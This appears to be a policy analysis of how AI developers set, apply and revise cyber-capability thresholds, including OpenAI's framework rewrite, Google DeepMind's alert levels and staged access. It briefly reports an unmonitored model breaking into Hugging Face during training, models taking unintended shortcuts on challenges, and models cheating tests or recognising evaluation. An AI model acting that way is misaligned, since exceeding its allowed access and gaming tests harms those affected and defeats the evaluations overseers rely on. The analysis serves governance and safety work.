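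The evidence is weaker for malware. One catastrophe OpenAI plans for is somebody using Astra to develop an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system. Halstead and Righetti identified the bottleneck for major worms as exploits that infect a machine remotely without any action by its user. Neither exploit from the expert-led tests is of this kind, because the browser attack starts when the browser opens a file and the operating-system attack starts from an existing account. Astra also did worst at evasion, the skill most specific to malware. On single-skill tests, Irregular measured a success rate of 52% for evasion, compared with 100% for finding and exploiting flaws and 100% for simulated network attacks. A developer with a separate malware threshold could reasonably have found Astra's results inconclusive in September and treated the model as "cannot rule out".

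### Google DeepMind's alert without a crossing

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, placing it above the alert level for cyberattacks. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models. Each challenge tested a single difficult task at the level of an experienced professional, such as developing an exploit for a known flaw. On two of the 11, the model had found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the records and counted both as solved because they judged that the model could probably have solved them properly.

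Google DeepMind then relied on a newer set of 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. It kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

This conclusion is open to two objections. First, the results on the new set were preliminary, and 13 failures are too few to rule out a one-in-five success rate on such attacks. Second, the failures are good evidence against full autonomy but weak evidence against uplift, which is what Google DeepMind's CCL is about. The company says that AI can make sophisticated attacks cheaper by fully or partly automating the key skills. A model that can't complete an attack alone may still save human attackers a lot of work, especially one that solves 11 of 12 hard bottleneck tasks.

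Google DeepMind had sensibly started on harder challenges because it expected the old ones to become inadequate. But a developer that switches to a harder test whenever a model passes the current one can indefinitely put off the conclusion that a model has crossed the threshold. It can avoid this by deciding, before it runs the new test, what score would count as crossing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also reached the alert level but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google was less definite about Gemini 4 Argon, introduced on 30 September. According to thezvi's summary, the safety assessment in its model card could not rule out "various thresholds". Google first gave the model only to trusted cyber defenders because of its advanced cyber abilities (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*), offering it through the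 Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The restriction is consistent with a finding that Google could not rule out the cyber CCL, but a company might also restrict a model it believed was below the threshold, as Google DeepMind's precautions for Gemini 3 Pro show.

### Anthropic's restriction without a threshold

Anthropic also restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in April 2026. By then the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no cyber threshold, so the restriction could not have been based on one there, although its separate Frontier Compliance Framework has tiers for cyber offence.

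The restriction shows that a developer can act on a dangerous ability without having promised to do so, but such a decision is difficult for outsiders to judge. Because OpenAI published the word "many", critics can question whether its two hardened systems qualify. When a policy sets no level, they can't check a model against it or use it to predict whether Anthropic would restrict the next model with similar abilities.

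### What outside evaluators could check

Irregular's work on Astra is the most useful outside check on these decisions because it tested the model's abilities directly. OpenAI published the awkward result about hardened targets alongside the impressive ones, which makes its account more credible. But Irregular only supplied evidence for the decision, which OpenAI made itself.

Outsiders can't yet repeat the tests on the browser and operating system. OpenAI withheld the products' names, their exact settings and how the exploits worked, because many machines may still be unpatched. It sent the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they are real. But outsiders must rely on OpenAI's judgement of whether both targets were hardened, as the definition requires. The company could publish the products' names and settings once most users have installed the patches.

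Google DeepMind's outside testers evaluated Gemini 3 Pro independently, using methods they designed. They found that it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. They tested an earlier version than the one Google released, but the company considered the two similar enough. Google DeepMind's security team then judged that the testers' results agreed with the company's internal ones.

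Longer reports do not necessarily make decisions easier to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on threat models, the CCL assessment, elicitation and outside testing for cybersecurity, but thezvi, who read all 217 pages, complains that he could not tell what some of the scores meant. A score helps an outsider check a decision only if the developer also says what score would have changed it. Developers could also give outside evaluators the threshold's exact wording along with the model, and publish the evaluators' verdict next to their own.

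## Setting a threshold before any model reaches it

Developers write thresholds in advance to avoid picking a convenient one after seeing a model's results. OpenAI, for example, chose the words "many" and "hardened" more than a year before it had to apply them to Astra. But setting a threshold early means guessing how fast models will improve, what attackers will already have and how good defences will be, and developers can still rewrite the threshold when a model gets close.

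### How early the alert has to come

A developer needs time to finish testing a model and build its safeguards, so it sets an alert level below the threshold. Suppose that the relevant ability doubles every *T* months and that testing and safeguards together take *L* months. As a share of the threshold, the alert level can be no higher than:

> alert level = 2<sup>−L/T</sup>

If the work takes six months, the alert level is 59% of the threshold when ability doubles every eight months and 41% when it doubles every 4.7 months.

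In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether these results were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The table shows how much warning a developer gets if it guesses the rate wrongly. The third column applies the alert level to METR's sample threshold, which concerns challenges that take an expert eight hours.

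| Doubling time the developer assumes | Alert level | Alert level for an eight-hour threshold | Warning if the true doubling time is 4.7 months | Warning if it is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 59% | 4.8 hours | 3.5 months | 6 months |
| 4.7 months | 41% | 3.3 hours | 6 months | 10.2 months |
| 3 months | 25% | 2 hours | 9.4 months | 16 months |

A developer that used the slower rate would have 2.5 months less than it needed to prepare if the faster rate turned out to be right. If it made the opposite mistake, it would start about four months earlier than necessary. Starting early mostly means extra testing, so the developer should assume the fastest plausible rate. The objection is that a very low alert level stops being informative. With a three-month doubling time, the alert in this example comes at two-hour tasks, and a developer might spend more than a year preparing for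 a danger that is still far off.

Mythos Preview arrived sooner than even the faster rate would have predicted. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview, announced about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend for the best models. But if ability did grow that fast, an alert level of 41% would give less than two months' warning.

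Measured ability also rises in steps, because developers test particular models at particular times. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below Critical on 26 June 2026, and six weeks later it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. The preparation time in the formula should therefore include the gap between tests. If a developer tests every three months and needs six months for the rest of its preparation, *L* is nine months and the alert level falls to 27%.

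The developer can instead shorten the preparation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. But the developer may design early safeguards for the wrong danger, since nobody has seen what the model can do. The other option is to wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back. A developer willing to wait can tolerate a bad forecast, but it loses sales while competitors catch up.

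All these calculations use task length as a stand-in for danger. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also warns that models fail some tasks people do quickly and complete others people find hard. The trend is fairly steady, since the doubling time before Mythos stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

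The stand-in is especially weak for malware, because the tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites, not whether a program spreads or evades detection. Doubling the task length from four to eight hours may add no danger if evasion is the bottleneck, or a great deal if the extra hours allow the model to build a new kind of exploit. An alert level based on spread or evasion would be more relevant, but a developer would need results from several generations of models to know how fast those abilities grow.

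### A baseline that moves

A threshold based on uplift can also fail gradually, because its baseline may move. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline. The post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it lets risk build up from one release to the next.

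Suppose that six companies each release two models a year, and that each company accepts a model if it raises the expected harm from cyberattacks by no more than 10% above its level with existing models. If every model adds the full 10%, expected harm after a year is 1.1<sup>12</sup>, or about 3.1, times its original level, even though every company followed its rule.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The practice is unusual. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

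OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for some dangers but not for cyberattacks. It compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and a model's help with AI research to researchers' output in 2024. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers only to "existing bottlenecks". If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that its own model removes nothing. Adding a baseline year to the cybersecurity definition would close this gap.

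The argument for a moving baseline is that withholding what is freely available prevents nothing. If anyone can download a model that writes evasive malware, attackers can switch to it when another model refuses them, while defenders lose a useful tool. OpenAI's framework therefore allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

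Williams and colleagues reply that the argument depends on conditions that may not hold. Attackers have to know that the other model will help them and be able to switch to it, which can be difficult if they must run it on their own hardware. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a company's model and 700 of them would switch to an open-weight one. Effective safeguards on the company's model would still stop the other 300. The argument also requires that the two models be no more useful together than separately. Finally, the company must judge a rival model's abilities and safeguards from outside, when it may struggle to judge even its own.

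Courts do not always accept this reasoning either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions all of them would be liable. A company that had recognized a risk, added safeguards and later removed them would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

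The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) separates deciding whether a model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards from deciding whether it is safe enough to release with them. This suggests a compromise in which a developer could use a fixed baseline for the first decision and consider what is already available only in the second. The developer would then have to admit that its model is dangerous before arguing that a particular safeguard would achieve nothing.

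The weakness of this compromise is that almost every new model will eventually cross a threshold with a fixed baseline, just as almost every coding model can now write simple malware. Crossing the threshold will then reveal little about any one model, but it will still show how much risk has built up across the industry. Alaga and Chen want developers to prepare to reduce that total risk before it becomes unacceptable, and no single company can reduce it by restricting its own model.

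### Defences that move

The same level of ability can become more or less dangerous as its targets change. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.

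These figures are OpenAI's own, but they show how the same ability can justify a Critical rating and also leave attackers fewer flaws to use. Suppose a browser has 100 serious flaws and a model can find 60 of them. If defenders use the model first and fix all 60, an attacker with the same model will find little, since it misses most of the remaining flaws. But if a fifth of users don't install the patches, the attacker can still use all 60 flaws against them, and can study the patches to locate those flaws. The model then becomes less dangerous to people who update promptly, but may become more dangerous to everyone else.

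The order in which people get access therefore matters as much as the ability itself. A model that defenders have for three months before anyone else is less dangerous than an identical one released to everybody at once. This supports responding to a crossed threshold with staged access. It does little to justify raising the threshold, because the model's ability has not changed and someone could still steal the weights during those three months.

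A developer could allow for better defences by keeping a general term such as "hardened" in the threshold and updating the test network on fixed dates. If defences improve, a model that once crossed the threshold might then fall below it. But Stelling and colleagues note that new methods of attack or better supporting software can make stronger safeguards necessary even when the model stays the same.

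A developer that updates the test network could use improvements at well-run companies to justify removing safeguards while hospitals and small firms still have old software. To avoid this, the developer could test the model on two networks, one with the best current defences and one with typical defences, and relax safeguards only when the model fails on both.

### How OpenAI rewrote its thresholds

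OpenAI has published two versions of its cyber thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels, from Low to Critical, and described its estimates of where they should lie as speculative. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. The table compares the main provisions.

| Provision | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Makes attackers more productive at key tasks, for example by saving "more than 2x" time | Removed | Loses an early mark and a number |
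| High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out whole operations from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks by automating operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Probably easier to reach |
| Critical, exploits | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to reach |
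| Critical, whole attacks | Novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The same | None |
| Release | Only if risk after safeguards is Medium or lower | High models allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Harder for outsiders to check |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards | Looser |

The time-saving figure appeared in the Medium level as an example of an efficiency gain on tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack or avoiding detection. OpenAI could release a Medium model, so removing the figure did not remove a barrier to release. OpenAI explained that it had not used the Low and Medium levels when applying the framework. That is a fair reason to drop a label, but an uplift trial can measure this kind of gain, and OpenAI could have kept Medium as an alert level for High.

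The change to Critical made the threshold stricter by lowering the level of capability that meets it. No tester could show that a model can exploit all software, so a company could have used the 2023 wording to avoid ever applying this part of the definition. Astra's successes against two hardened systems would not have come close to meeting the 2023 wording. The 2025 wording allowed OpenAI to conclude in September 2026 that Astra met the threshold.

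The release rule is harder to judge. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate precautions, and even critical-risk ones if a rival had already released something similar, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium risk. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But OpenAI planned at the time to run the same evaluations with and without safeguards, and the safeguards had to bring the score down to medium or below before release. Since 2025, the company's leaders have instead judged whether the safeguards are sufficient. This lets them consider more evidence, but also gives them more room to reach a convenient conclusion.

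The 2025 version also left its most important provision unfinished. It required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that revision, objected that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical ability, and expressed particular concern about the cyber thresholds. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

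OpenAI ran out of time to revise its Preparedness Framework in advance. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it did so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document largely dating from 2023. OpenAI also paused some frontier RL training for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold.

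OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites both Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence of growing risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke in because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for all models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

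If the strength of a safeguard depends on how capable the developer thinks a model is, underestimating the model also weakens the safeguard that would have caught the error. Better wording can't solve this problem, so basic protections such as monitoring and isolation should start well below the threshold. The objection is that these protections use a fifth more computing, which is a lot for models that turn out to be harmless.

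### Telling learning from loosening

A developer may revise a threshold because it has learned something or because the old one has become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish logs of their changes and the reasons for them. These logs help, but a company can write a plausible reason for almost any change.

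A reason for changing a threshold is more convincing if it refers to evidence about danger. A large trial showing that a skill gives attackers no advantage would be a good reason to raise a threshold. A rival's decision to release a model without safeguards is evidence about the market, and only indirectly about what the developer's own model could do. By this standard, OpenAI's new wording for Critical looks like a result of learning, since it replaced an untestable condition and made the threshold easier to reach. The clause on rivals looks more like loosening, although OpenAI limited it with conditions. The removal of Medium could be either.

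Other companies' provisions on rivals changed in a similar way. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to relax its restrictions in response to a competitor only during an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Its October 2024 version broadened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had no such provision, but in February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but still allowed itself to lower security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

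All three companies therefore gave themselves more freedom to respond to their rivals between October 2024 and April 2025. Competition or the spread of capable open-weight models explains this better than test results, which would be unlikely to lead three companies to the same change at almost the same time. The spread of open-weight models would count as learning about the world, if not about the companies' own models. Google DeepMind's partial retreat shows that a company can also reverse such a change.

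Changing a threshold before testing a model is less suspicious than changing it after seeing the results. OpenAI began its 2026 rewrite just as a model appeared to reach the top level, which is very suspicious by this standard. But that was also when the company learned most about what such a model could do, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the rewrite loosened the threshold.

Applying the old and new versions of a threshold to the same models would give the best evidence of whether a developer has loosened it. If Astra or GPT-6 Cyber falls below Critical under the rewritten framework, and OpenAI has no new evidence that they are less dangerous, OpenAI has loosened the threshold. If both models stay at Critical and OpenAI adds clearer requirements for safeguards, the change is an improvement. Publishing both classifications would take little extra work because OpenAI already has the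 test results.

### Making a threshold hard to change

Developers can make revisions to a threshold more trustworthy by deciding more of the details in advance. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group then weighs the test results with other evidence. OpenAI could give the threshold scores to an outside evaluator in confidence before testing begins, so that nobody could change them later without the evaluator noticing, and other developers could not train their models to score just below them.

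A fixed test may still give the wrong result, because models can saturate it, cheat or recognize that they are being tested. The developer therefore has to be able to add tests. To prevent abuse, it can let a new test overturn a reassuring result at any time, but require an outside evaluator to agree before a new test overturns an alarming one. Under this rule, Google DeepMind could have given Gemini 3 Pro the harder challenges, but could not have relied on the model's failure at them unless an outside evaluator agreed.

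Using several tiers also helps, because reaching a lower one warns the developer about the next and lets it practise its response. But OpenAI dropped its Medium level, which required nothing. To last, each tier must require the developer to do something, even if only to run a larger test or start building safeguards.

Fixed review dates would stop a developer from reviewing a threshold only when it becomes a nuisance. The usual yearly schedule would be too slow. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year but only about 2.4-fold in six months. Reviewing every six months would keep the threshold more current but give the developer twice as many opportunities to weaken it. A sensible rule would let stricter thresholds take effect immediately and apply looser ones only to models whose training has not yet begun.

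Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds that allow for uncertainty, so that developers know when they are approaching one. For example, a developer could promise to add safeguards once there is more than a 10% chance that its model lets beginners write self-spreading malware. This promise would remain meaningful when the tests changed, and the developer could raise its estimate gradually as evidence arrived, for instance by using a Bayesian network. But no test measures the probability directly, and a developer with a launch planned could easily lower its estimate from 12% to 9%. Independent forecasters would have less reason to understate it, but they can also be wrong, as the forecasts about elite exploits in Halstead and Righetti's survey suggest. Probabilities are therefore more useful for setting an alert level, where a mistake is less serious, than as the only threshold.

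Most of these rules need someone who can refuse a change, and few companies have such a person or body even internally. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee OpenAI's decisions about safeguards, but it belongs to the same organization.

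An outside body with a veto would be slower and would know less about the models. It might also block a justified change out of caution. Limiting its veto to changes that loosen a threshold, and giving it 30 days to decide while the old threshold stays in force, would reduce the delay and the risk of blocking justified changes. Laws such as California's fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company an incentive to rewrite the framework first. The veto would remove that incentive. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, though, a company can leave it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.
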